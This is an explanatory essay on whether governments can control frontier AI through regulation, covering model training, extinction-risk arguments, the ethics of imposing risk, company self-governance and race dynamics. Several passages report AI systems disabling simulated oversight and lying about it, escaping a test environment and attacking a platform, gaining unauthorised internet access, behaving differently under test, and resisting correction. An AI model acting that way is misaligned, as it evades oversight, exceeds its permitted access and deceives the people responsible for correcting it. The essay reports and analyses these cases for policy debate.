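# Whether states can secure control of advanced AI through regulation

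## Advanced AI, the claimed risks and who decides today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work on their successors. Unlike older AI programs, which each did one job, a general-purpose system can write text and software, analyse images, search the web and operate a computer. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Some of the people building them believe that later systems could kill everyone or permanently cripple civilisation. If they are even partly right, it matters a great deal who decides what gets built.

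"Control" has two senses in this debate. Technical control is the ability of a system's operators to make it do what they intend, correct it and switch it off. Authority is the power to decide what anyone may build and to enforce that decision. Arguments about regulation concern authority, but authority is of little use where technical control fails, since a government can revoke a company's licence and still face a system that the company cannot shut down. The technical problem is unsolved for the most advanced systems. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as TheWrap reported. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

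### How a frontier model is made

Making a frontier model takes compute (the processing power of specialised chips), data, and algorithms (the procedures by which the model learns). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

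Developers first gather and filter huge amounts of text, images and code. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run this data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, for weeks or months. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to reduce the model's errors. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Engineers do not write the model's abilities by hand, so developers cannot fully predict what it will do. In post-training, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Finally, they connect the model to tools such as a browser, a memory and a means of running code. The result can be an agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. The company may use the model internally, sell access to it, or publish the weights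 for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

An outside authority could step in at several points along the way.

| Point | Possible intervention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | Restrict sales, or register large buyers | Cheaper training methods reduce the need for chips |
| Before a large training run | Require notice or a permit above a set amount of compute | Compute is only a rough guide to danger |
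| After training, before internal use | Require tests and outside inspection | Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use |
| Release | Require approval | The company's own staff may already have used the model for months |
| After release | Monitor use, order withdrawal | Nobody can recall published weights |

Compute is the easiest input for outsiders to observe, because chips and data centres are large, expensive and come from few suppliers. But distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", makes compute less useful as a point of intervention. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who refined highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it helps other developers catch up, which means that limits on compute restrain the leading developers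 more effectively than those behind them.

Outsiders know least about how companies use their models internally, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover this stage. Internal use is becoming more important because companies now use their models to develop the next ones. In the full version of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, a system helps to build a better system, which does the same again with less human work. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Researchers disagree about how far the loop has closed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers between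 1 and 9 October 2026 and found that 26.2% thought AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, another 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years.

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described AI agents that customers use to contact suppliers, negotiate contracts and make sales calls, though the agents still make errors. It also reported that scientists had used AI to solve decades-old mathematical problems and to help design new viruses.

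### Three routes to catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The claim that AI poses such a risk rests on three arguments, which concern loss of control, catastrophic misuse, and seizure of power. Any one of them could be correct even if the other two are wrong.

The argument that people could lose control of AI starts with how models are trained. Developers reward behaviour that looks right, and the model may learn something other than what they meant. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but companies are building agents that pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and almost any goal is easier to reach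 for a system that stays switched on and has resources. A capable system with a wrong goal would therefore tend to conceal its conduct and resist correction. People might be unable to stop it if it also surpassed them at planning, persuasion and hacking.

Bengio and colleagues reduce the argument to three conditions, all of which must hold. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, although models in laboratory tests had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. They made this judgement before July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging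 Face.

People can misuse an AI system catastrophically even when it has no fault. Knowledge that helps a scientist develop a vaccine can also help an attacker develop a pathogen. A model that gives expert guidance reduces the training an attacker needs, so more people can attempt mass killing, and with a contagious agent one success may be enough. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, rates the feasibility of laboratory protocols written by AI systems on a ten-point scale. The scores for bacteriology and virology passed the institute's threshold of five during 2025, and bacteriology stood close to nine in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. Even with a good protocol, attackers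 must still obtain materials and work with them, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to say how much these barriers still hold people back. An attack that killed millions would still fall far short of extinction, so misuse counts as an existential risk only on the assumption that an engineered disease, or a war it set off, could do lasting damage to civilisation as a whole.

Someone could use AI to seize power even if engineers fully solve the technical problem. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did these people's work and reliably obeyed whoever commanded them would remove that check. A president, a general or a company's chief executive could then take power with few accomplices and keep it indefinitely. Humanity would survive, but most people would permanently lose any say in their future.

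The remedies for different risks conflict. Putting all advanced AI into a single guarded facility would keep it away from terrorists, but would also make that facility an ideal target for anyone who wanted to seize power.

### How far experts disagree

The experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite disagree about whether human extinction through loss of control is plausible. Those who consider it implausible think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time. The two sides have different forecasts of what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. Nobody can settle these questions by looking at today's systems alone.

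Alarm grew in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, TheWrap reported. Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%, but called the risk from present models low. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence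 Could Kill Humans*.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and concentration of power at 18%. The study counted as a catastrophe any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (a severe hurricane can cost that much), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The results are therefore weak evidence about extinction, for which IDM cites an older forecasting tournament that estimated the chance from AI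 this century at near 3%.

The October survey by Cybernews found mixed opinion among researchers. It was very plausible to 30.4% of respondents, and somewhat plausible to 33.3%, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. With 103 respondents, the margin of error for that share is about ten percentage points even if the sample was random, and there is no sign that it was.

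These numbers are easy to misread because they cover different periods. If the danger stays constant, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 3% risk over the rest of the century is about 0.04% a year, some 25 times lower. The numbers are also judgements that cannot be checked against a record. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can compare forecasts with outcomes over hundreds of days, but human extinction has no past cases and would leave nobody to check the forecast. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The people who offer them are also a self-selected group, since many chose the field because the danger worried them. Sceptics add that frightening claims help companies attract investors.

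The estimates show that many people who know the technology well do not regard the danger as negligible. Repeated surveys with the same wording could also show which way opinion is moving. But the estimates cannot establish whether the true figure is 1% or 20%, so a policy that makes sense at only one of those values would be based on a guess.

### Who decides today

For now, executives at AI companies decide when to start a training run, which test results are good enough, and whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn company practices into legal duties.

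Anthropic's arrangements are unusually well documented because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board. It is planned to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust could dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it appoints. Mowshowitz reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company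 Novartis and a former White House official.

This structure shields the company from its investors better than most, but it gives the wider public no vote. Money also constrains the founders in other ways. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, which the company can hardly pay if it stops building better models. Competition constrains them too, so although each company decides what it builds, none of them decides the pace. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

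Chip suppliers are a second influential group. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, produce them. Google also designs its own chips. Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, $89 billion of it from data centres. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares at first fell by more than 14% when Huang, its co-founder and chief executive for 33 years, resigned on 12 November, and that an analyst warned of uncertainty well beyond Nvidia because the whole industry depends on its chips. This dependence gives governments an opportunity, since a rule that binds a few suppliers reaches nearly every developer.

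### The instruments of state control

The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists proposals that range from the use of existing laws to permanent pauses and new international institutions. Most of them use one or more of these instruments:

- Disclosure: developers must tell the public or an authority what they build and what their tests find.
- Audit: an outside body inspects a developer's systems and safety practices.
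- Liability: developers pay for the harm their systems cause.
- Licensing: nobody may carry out an activity until a public authority has approved it.
- Moratorium: the state forbids a defined activity for a limited time, or until certain conditions hold.
- Ban: the state forbids the activity with no intention of allowing it later.
- State ownership: one or more governments own the developer or run the development themselves.

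Under disclosure, audit and liability rules, a company may go ahead unless someone shows that it has broken a rule or done harm. Licensing reverses this burden of proof by requiring the company to make its case first. In *Taking control*, an early call for strict limits, Miotti and Wasil (2023) objected mainly that the companies' voluntary safety policies treated frontier AI as safe until auditors proved otherwise. They wanted developers to demonstrate safety before building, as they said other high-risk industries must. If nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, a licensing rule that requires proof amounts to a moratorium on building one.

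## Who has the right to decide

Suppose that building a superintelligent system carried a 1% chance of human extinction. Nobody knows the real figure, but a specific number makes the arguments easier to follow. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing them all means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Suppose also that, if all went well, the system would find cures that saved 100 million lives. A 99% chance of that means 99 million expected lives saved, which exceeds the expected deaths by 19 million.

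If this sum alone determined whether the gamble was justified, anyone could take it, including a company, a president or a rich enthusiast. Several traditions in moral and political philosophy deny that the sum is enough, though they disagree about why and about who may decide.

### Risk without consent

The sum applies the rule of expected utility: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains that the rule works well for car safety. A regulator who follows it in every decision about car safety will keep deaths to a minimum, because good and bad luck even out over thousands of accidents. Luck cannot even out over a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, even if every human decision followed the rule.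 In the extreme case of extinction, there is no second try, and the 80 million deaths are an average that matches neither possible outcome, since the gamble kills either nobody or everybody.

Many people want to give large disasters extra weight, which the expected-value rule forbids. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies means 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die means 0.0005. The rule therefore requires us to prefer the second, however much we fear a large accident. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that some people value the rule as protection against excessive caution. We cannot use arithmetic to choose between these attitudes. How many cures we should give up to avoid a small chance of extinction is a moral question, and someone needs the authority to answer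 it.

The rule also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. A repairman can stop it at a 90% risk of dying, or the operators can vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk each, which makes ten expected deaths. Under the rule, the repairman should go in, but Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to treat him so unfairly. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, denied that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, because there are only separate people with one life each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* argues that his reasoning has a gap, because a utilitarian can hold that less harm is better, whoever suffers it. Still, the AI gamble affects people very differently. A patient with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 1% risk for the prospect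 of a cure, while a healthy ten-year-old has less to gain and more to lose.

These objections support an argument about rights:

1. Everyone has a right that others do not expose them to a risk of death, unless some exception applies.
2. Whoever builds a system with a 1% chance of causing extinction exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. No exception applies.
4. Therefore nobody may build it.

The first premise needs exceptions. An absolute right not to be put at risk would stop people from driving through any town where others live, and Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, calls the consequences of such a right entirely implausible in societies that depend on technology. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, looked for a threshold of probability below which a risk no longer violates anyone's rights, but found no principled way to set it. The threshold could fall as the harm grows, so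 that a risk violates rights once its expected harm reaches a fixed amount. But in a tradition where stealing a penny violates someone's rights, there is no minimum harm from which to work out that amount.

The lack of an exact line matters less in extreme cases. *Risk Ethics* contrasts a driver who has a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, which is plainly unacceptable, with one whose chance is 1 in a billion. A 1% chance is much closer to the first. Even a 1 in a billion risk seems less acceptable when it is a risk of extinction, because with 8 billion people alive it means eight expected deaths. Someone who thinks AI could never cause extinction will reject the second premise, and no existing estimate can prove them wrong.

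For everyone else the third premise matters most, and consent is the obvious exception to try first. If consent means each person's actual agreement, everyone has a veto. Hansson objects that neighbours could then block one another's cars and coal fires until society came to a stop. Philosophers have therefore asked what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do best. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility. Applied to AI, Rawls's rule would probably forbid the gamble and Harsanyi's would approve it at the odds above, so the result depends on the attitude to risk that each author assumes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that the thought experiment helps with real risks at all.

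Compensation is another possible exception. Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: prohibit it, allow it if the agent compensates those who are harmed, or allow it if the agent pays everyone put at risk. Compensation after an extinction would be impossible because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Paying everyone beforehand is conceivable but prohibitively expensive. If each person asked for $10,000 to run a 1% risk of death, the bill would be $80 trillion, about a hundred times what Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. Prohibition therefore seems to be the only one of the three options left.

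An AI company could reply that cheap medicine and higher incomes would compensate everyone. People already accept a similar bargain on the roads, where drivers accept danger from one another in return for the same freedom to drive. Hansson tries to turn this idea into a general test by improving on one rule after another.

| A person may expose someone to a risk only if ... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
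| 1. greater benefits to anyone at all outweigh it | One group may gamble with another group's lives |
| 2. greater benefits to the exposed person outweigh it | It would stop all car traffic |
| 3. rule 2 holds, or several people run the same risk in a system that is worth it for the exposed person | People cannot trade one kind of risk for another |
| 4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage | A protected class may leave dangerous work to people who barely gain from the system |
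| 5. the system in rule 4 is also equitable | Its terms still need to be specified |

Hansson's own proposal is the fifth rule. It could permit the AI gamble without unanimous agreement, but only if each person benefited overall and received a fair share of the gains. Nobody guarantees that today. A farmer in a poor country who never gets access to the new cures would bear the same 1% risk as the company's founders, who could become immensely rich. Under the argument from rights, the gamble is therefore wrong on present terms if the risk is anywhere near 1%, though it could become permissible if those terms changed.

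A lucky outcome would not change this verdict. An engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing has made the wrong decision even if the bridge holds. A government's permission would not change the verdict either, since the government would be imposing the same risk on the same people.

### Public opinion as a substitute for consent

Polls can sample public opinion on AI, although nobody can ask all 8 billion people for permission. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported after the American congressional elections of November 2026 that four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slowed development. The share among Republicans was almost as high. He also reported that 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These figures are second-hand, and the exact questions are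 uncertain because Wiblin does not name the pollsters. The first question mentions slower development as a drawback, which makes it harder to agree with than a question that asks only about safety.

Miotti and Wasil cited similar results from YouGov polls in Britain and the United States in 2023. In these polls, 82% preferred to slow AI development, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 74% thought that policy should prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. The figures came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and from Control AI, the campaign group for which Miotti and Wasil both worked. Campaigners choose questions that suit them, and three years is a long time in this field, so the polls are weak evidence of current opinion. Still, the similarity between two sets of figures so far apart in time is notable.

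Answering a poll falls far short of the consent a patient gives to an operation, because the patient knows what the surgeon will do, has heard the risks, and can refuse. Someone who answers a poll may have thought about the subject for ten seconds and cannot refuse anything. A majority also cannot waive the rights of a minority. Even if 67% of Americans had welcomed the gamble, the others would still have faced it against their will.

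Polls are better at refuting a claim of consent than at establishing one. A company might say that the public has tacitly accepted the risk, for instance by buying its products, but a customer who uses a chatbot to write letters has not agreed to the risks of later models. If two-thirds of people think that development is moving too fast, it is hard to believe that the public has tacitly accepted the risk.

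Elections give firmer authority because they transfer power, but voters decide many issues at once. Wiblin guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the Democrats' large victory in 2026. The winners cannot easily pass binding AI rules anyway, since President Trump opposes them and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. American elections also exclude most of the people at risk, since about 96% of those whom human extinction would kill live in other countries.

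### The claims of everyone affected

Many democratic theorists regard this exclusion as a fault. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) states the principle that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. If a decision to build superintelligence affects every living person, then under this principle no company or single government may make it alone. To a Nigerian or a Brazilian, the American and Chinese governments are both outsiders taking risks with other people's lives.

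The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who gets to vote. *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* therefore extends the principle to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everyone everywhere a vote on everything. Goodin later accepted, in *Democratically Binding* (2011), that an ideal democracy could have no outer limit on who votes, but he thought there must be limits on what voters can decide.

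Most decisions don't seem to require consulting the whole world. Peruvians, for example, have little stake in Belgian parking rules. National electorates are a rough but workable approximation of the people a decision affects, because people who live near one another usually affect one another most. Extinction is one of the few subjects on which this approximation fails completely, because it would affect everyone.

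Angell and Huseby also ask, in *The All Affected Principle*, whether people with more at stake should have weightier votes. The danger of extinction gives little reason for this, since each person stands to lose one life. The benefits of AI give more reason, because the sick have more to gain from rapid progress than the healthy. A country that banned AI research on its own might deprive patients elsewhere of a cure, so the principle also counts to some degree against a national ban. Defenders of a ban can answer that withholding a benefit wrongs people less than endangering them, but that distinction doesn't come from the principle itself.

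A rival theory gives the vote to everyone who is subject to the law. It favors national governments more, because American citizens must obey American AI rules and foreigners mostly need not. It also gives the public no vote inside a company, because a company's decisions are not laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, defend the most credible version they can find, but conclude that it still has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle as a supplement.

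The right to decide is best understood as a matter of degree. An elected government represents more of the affected people than a board of directors does, and many governments acting under a treaty represent still more. Miotti and Wasil proposed a multinational consortium with the exclusive right to conduct frontier research, so that the world could oversee that research democratically. But many governments in such a body would not be democratic, and their citizens would have a say only through rulers they did not choose. As the only lawful developer, the consortium would also hold extraordinary power over everyone else.

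### Power that nobody can check

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an old republican idea about why such power is wrong. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master stays kind. Pettit calls this domination. A person dominates others if he can interfere in their lives as he pleases and they have no control over it. Applied to AI, the argument is that domination is wrong even when the dominating party behaves well, and that people who can build an overwhelmingly powerful technology without any outside check dominate everyone else. Their position is therefore wrong, however decent they may be.

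Unlike the argument about consent, this one does not depend on a 1% risk of death. If engineers proved a superintelligent system to be perfectly safe, the objection to imposing that risk would disappear. But the system's owner could still decide who received its medicines, whose work it replaced and whose army it assisted, and everyone else would have to hope that the owner was generous.

Anthropic's trust illustrates the difference between good intentions and a check on power. If the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together, it restrains them only as long as they want it to, and the public cannot enforce that restraint.

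States can dominate in the same way. If an official could grant or refuse AI licences without having to give reasons or face an appeal in court, every developer would depend on that official's favour. Elections, independent courts and a free press reduce the problem for a country's own citizens, although governments have abused powers despite all three. These safeguards do much less for foreigners. An American president making decisions about AI is hardly more accountable to someone in Jakarta than a company in San Francisco is.

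Critics of Pettit point out that a large enough gang of neighbours could always overpower any one of us. If the mere possibility of interference amounts to domination, then everyone dominates everyone, so they argue that the likelihood of interference should count instead. Defenders can reply that the neighbours would have to conspire and evade the police, whereas a company's board need only hold a vote. Arguably, though, a company that builds a risky product doesn't "interfere" with anyone, since it gives no orders. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, gives a broader reason for wanting a say, which is that people without one are likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control. That description fits people exposed to a dangerous machine just as well as it fits people who must obey a master.

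### Whether those who know most should decide

An obvious drawback of public control is that most people know very little about AI. This is the starting point for the argument from competence, according to which important decisions should lie with those most likely to make them well. The people who build frontier systems understand them best, so on this argument they should decide.

The second premise is true of many technical questions. Engineers at the company know how they trained a model, which tests it passed and what broke in the last version. But their knowledge does not extend to what matters most in this debate, as Hubinger and Hinton both admit.

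A stronger objection is that the first premise combines the technical question of how likely a system is to escape control with the non-technical question of how large a risk is acceptable, to whom and in return for what. A surgeon knows the death rate of an operation better than the patient does, but this does not entitle the surgeon to operate without asking. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, treats the choice of who should evaluate a risk, and by which rules, as an ethical issue in its own right. She adds that society's risks are harder to justify than a fatty diet because people have less choice about them. In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson applied the same idea to AI, arguing that technologists alone should not decide which risks count, which harms matter and whose values a safe system should follow.

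Experts can answer the ethical question without noticing, or at least without telling anyone. Hansson mentions that the Pentagon secretly assigned values to an accidental nuclear strike and to a failure to respond to a nuclear attack, and based the design of command and control devices on them. The designers needed numbers of this kind, but engineering can't determine how much worse one of these disasters is than the other, and the people at risk might have wanted a say.

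In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate. When a company decides what score counts as failing a safety test, it also decides how many false alarms it will tolerate for each danger it catches. A legislature will not necessarily do well with the questions that belong to it, either. Wiblin expects that after a serious AI disaster a furious public would push politicians towards simple slogans, and that the typical legislator in the debate would know much less about AI than those involved now. That is a good reason to let experts estimate the danger, state how uncertain they are, and explain what each safeguard would cost. A body that answers to the public can then choose the level of risk. Developers have a poor claim even to estimate the danger alone, since they profit if the estimate is low.

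### Freedom to research and the burden of proof

A developer may object that nobody, however competent or representative, has the right to stop peaceful work. On this view, people may use their minds, money and machines as they please unless they harm others, and anyone who wants to forbid something must prove the harm. The developer would conclude that nobody may forbid frontier AI, since nobody has proved that it will cause a catastrophe.

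Freedom of inquiry is strongest where it protects thinking, publishing and criticism. A biologist may write whatever she likes about smallpox, but no country would let her grow the virus at home. Like growing the virus, a large training run is an act that could affect other people. The boundary is less clear when a researcher publishes an algorithm or a company publishes a model's weights, because each is both speech and the release of a working tool.

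One would expect developers who appeal to property rights to cite Nozick, but he supports them less than they might hope. He took the presumption of liberty seriously. A given epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, so a law against his driving restricts him and may protect nobody. Nozick suggested that people who, for their own safety, forbid someone an activity that is common and important in people's lives should compensate him for the disadvantage. But he thought you owe no compensation to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and that residents owe none to a manufacturer they prevent from using a very risky but efficient process.

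Frontier training is closer to the factory than to driving. A handful of companies do it, and a person forbidden to do it can live a normal life. On Nozick's view, a government that restricted it would therefore owe the developers no compensation, provided that the training really is very risky, which the two sides dispute.

A stricter libertarian could deny the state any authority here. Jared Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that Nozick's defence of even a minimal state fails at every step. But the example of Russian roulette depends only on the right of self-defence, which people have with or without a state. The case for a public authority is that private enforcers make mistakes. Nozick himself thought a protective agency could be justified in stopping someone from punishing a supposed wrongdoer until it had checked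 the facts. The same reasoning favours relying on an inspector with legal powers rather than on citizens who act on their own suspicions.

Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on developers because a society that waits for proof of an extinction risk may get it only when the extinction happens. Applied without limit, their reasoning would stop nearly everything, since anyone can describe a catastrophe that nobody can rule out. How far precaution should go under such uncertainty is a separate dispute.

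A fairer arrangement would split the burden of proof. Those who want to restrict an activity would first have to present credible evidence that a specific kind of system could do irreversible harm. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards work, which is reasonable because it has the system, the test results and the profits.

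## Self-regulation by AI companies: the case and the record

The AI industry still manages risk mostly through self-regulation, meaning safety rules that companies set, apply and can change themselves, alone or jointly. The case for it assumes that executives are better placed than officials to spot a danger and act on it, and that even those who are not unusually virtuous have their own reasons to do so.

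### The case for leaving it to the companies

The engineers who train a model know it best. An outside inspector would have to learn from them which safeguards had recently failed, and by then the engineers might be working on the next model.

Companies can also act faster than most legislatures. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models and restarted it after 11 days with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

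A company can apply one policy everywhere it operates, so borders matter less to it than to a government. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies signed the same safety commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories included OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai.

Disasters would hurt companies too, since customers would leave and investors would sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds that good conduct benefits companies even when nothing goes wrong. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, a process he calls a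 "race to the top".

Self-interest is a weaker safeguard against the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for it, so it has reason to prevent it. If the damage is $10 trillion, the company goes bankrupt and other people bear nine-tenths of the loss. Extinction would kill the founders too, but they might accept a risk for the chance of a fortune that other people would refuse to take.

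Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but doesn't trust the industry to police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change which direction is profitable.

### How a safety framework works

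A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy.

For biological weapons, for example, the company first describes the harm it fears, such as a model that helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. It then designs a test. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with a search engine, and another 100 attempt it with both a search engine and the model. If 5 people succeed in the first group and 30 in the second, the model would cross a threshold that the framework had set at a doubling of the success rate.

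The company must then add safeguards. To protect against malicious customers, it uses filters that block dangerous answers and checks who may use the model. It also tightens security around the weights, because a thief who obtained them could remove the filters. The company tests these defences, for instance by paying experts to break them, and a senior executive or committee decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. If no safeguard is good enough, under a strict framework the company may not release the model or even train it further.

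Each step leaves room for error. Testers who prompt a model badly will underestimate its abilities, and the model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. A trial with 200 people takes weeks, so companies often use quicker substitutes such as written questions, which are less closely related to real harm. The company also sets its own threshold and can change it.

### Why a careful company may still hurry

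Suppose a company believes that its new model needs three more months of safety work, and a rival is two months behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. The team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster in which everyone loses everything. If the winner's system is safe, the losing teams still get something, but greater "enmity" between the teams reduces how much.

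In a simple example, two equally skilled companies each choose between caution and speed. If one wins safely, the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets 40. If there is a disaster, both get 0. If both choose caution, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning. If only one chooses speed, it is sure to win, but there is a 20% chance of disaster. If both choose speed, each again has an even chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is still 20%.

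| | B chooses caution | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses caution** | A: 70, B: 70 | A: 32, B: 80 |
| **A chooses speed** | A: 80, B: 32 | A: 56, B: 56 |

The 70 is the average of 100 and 40, and the other figures are 80% of 100, 40 and 70. If B is cautious, A gets 80 from speed and 70 from caution. If B chooses speed, A gets 56 from speed and 32 from caution. Speed is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose speed and get 56, although each would have got 70 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead companies to choose speed even when their executives sincerely fear a disaster.

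The points are invented, but they illustrate what would make caution stable. If B could quickly detect that A had switched to speed, and switched too, A would end up nearer 56 points than 80, so cheating would leave it with fewer than the 70 it already had. This requires reliable inspection and enough time for B to respond before the race is over.

A large enough penalty for speed would also make caution the better choice, whether it came from fines, lost customers or higher insurance premiums. If the penalty exceeded 10 points, a company's best reply to a cautious rival would be caution. Above 24 points, caution would be best whatever the rival did. In arguing for a race to the top, Amodei is in effect claiming that the market already imposes such a penalty on careless companies.

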